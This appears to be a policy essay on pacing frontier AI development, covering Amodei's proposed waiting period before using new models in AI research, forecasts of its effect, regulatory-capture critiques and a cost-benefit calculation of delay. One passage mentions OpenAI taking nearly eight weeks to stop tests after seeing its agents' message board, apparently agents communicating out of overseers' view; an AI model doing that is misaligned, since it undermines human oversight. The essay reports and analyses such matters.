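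Regulators in other industries step in earlier. A drug company needs permission before it gives a new medicine even to its own employees, not just before it sells it. AI companies can use a new system internally without such permission, partly because testing software seemed harmless until recently.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, tries to close this gap by outlining a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the general pace of development. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that AI can be built safely.

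Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. It also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calls the 14-day promise so inadequate that it leaves him almost speechless. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waiting periods to an existing forecasting model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers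 keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that slowing down might buy an extra year or two.

These figures depend on a speculative forecast, and the wait is meant not only to delay superintelligence but also to give staff time to find faults before the model starts its most consequential work. Fourteen days looks short for finding faults. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks from first seeing its agents' message board to stopping the tests, and Anthropic took at least seven months to find the January break-in. A 60-day wait would have been just long enough in the first case and far too short in the second.

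### Capture and the cost of delay

Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Capture means that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Sacks had already argued in September that companies can slow down without Washington's permission (Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*), and that the major players were stirring up panic as a political ploy (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, raises a similar worry from the left, wanting regulation but not wanting Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

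Anthropic delayed its next model although no law required it to, which shows that Sacks is partly right. But it recommended a delay of 60 to 90 days for everyone and chose 14 for itself, which suggests that competition limits how far one company will slow down alone. Whether a rule helps established companies capture the market depends less on who proposed it than on how much a new company must spend to comply. Testing only above a high threshold of computing power, as Amodei proposed in June, would spare most small companies, while requiring evaluators at every developer would not. The auditors' independence matters too, because a company that pays its auditor and can replace it can strongly influence what the auditor finds.

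Delay also does harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If his forecast is even roughly right, many people who might otherwise have lived would die during a year's delay.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the trade. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 50 years, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. Delaying by d years gives up d years of benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about

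d/50

The threshold is 2 percentage points for a one-year delay and about 0.7 points for the 126 days in Gould and Bostock's forecast. It would be lower if the calculation also counted the lives lost in the catastrophe, and higher if a less careful rival used the time to catch up. Nobody can yet measure how much a given delay lowers the risk, which depends mainly on what developers do with the time.
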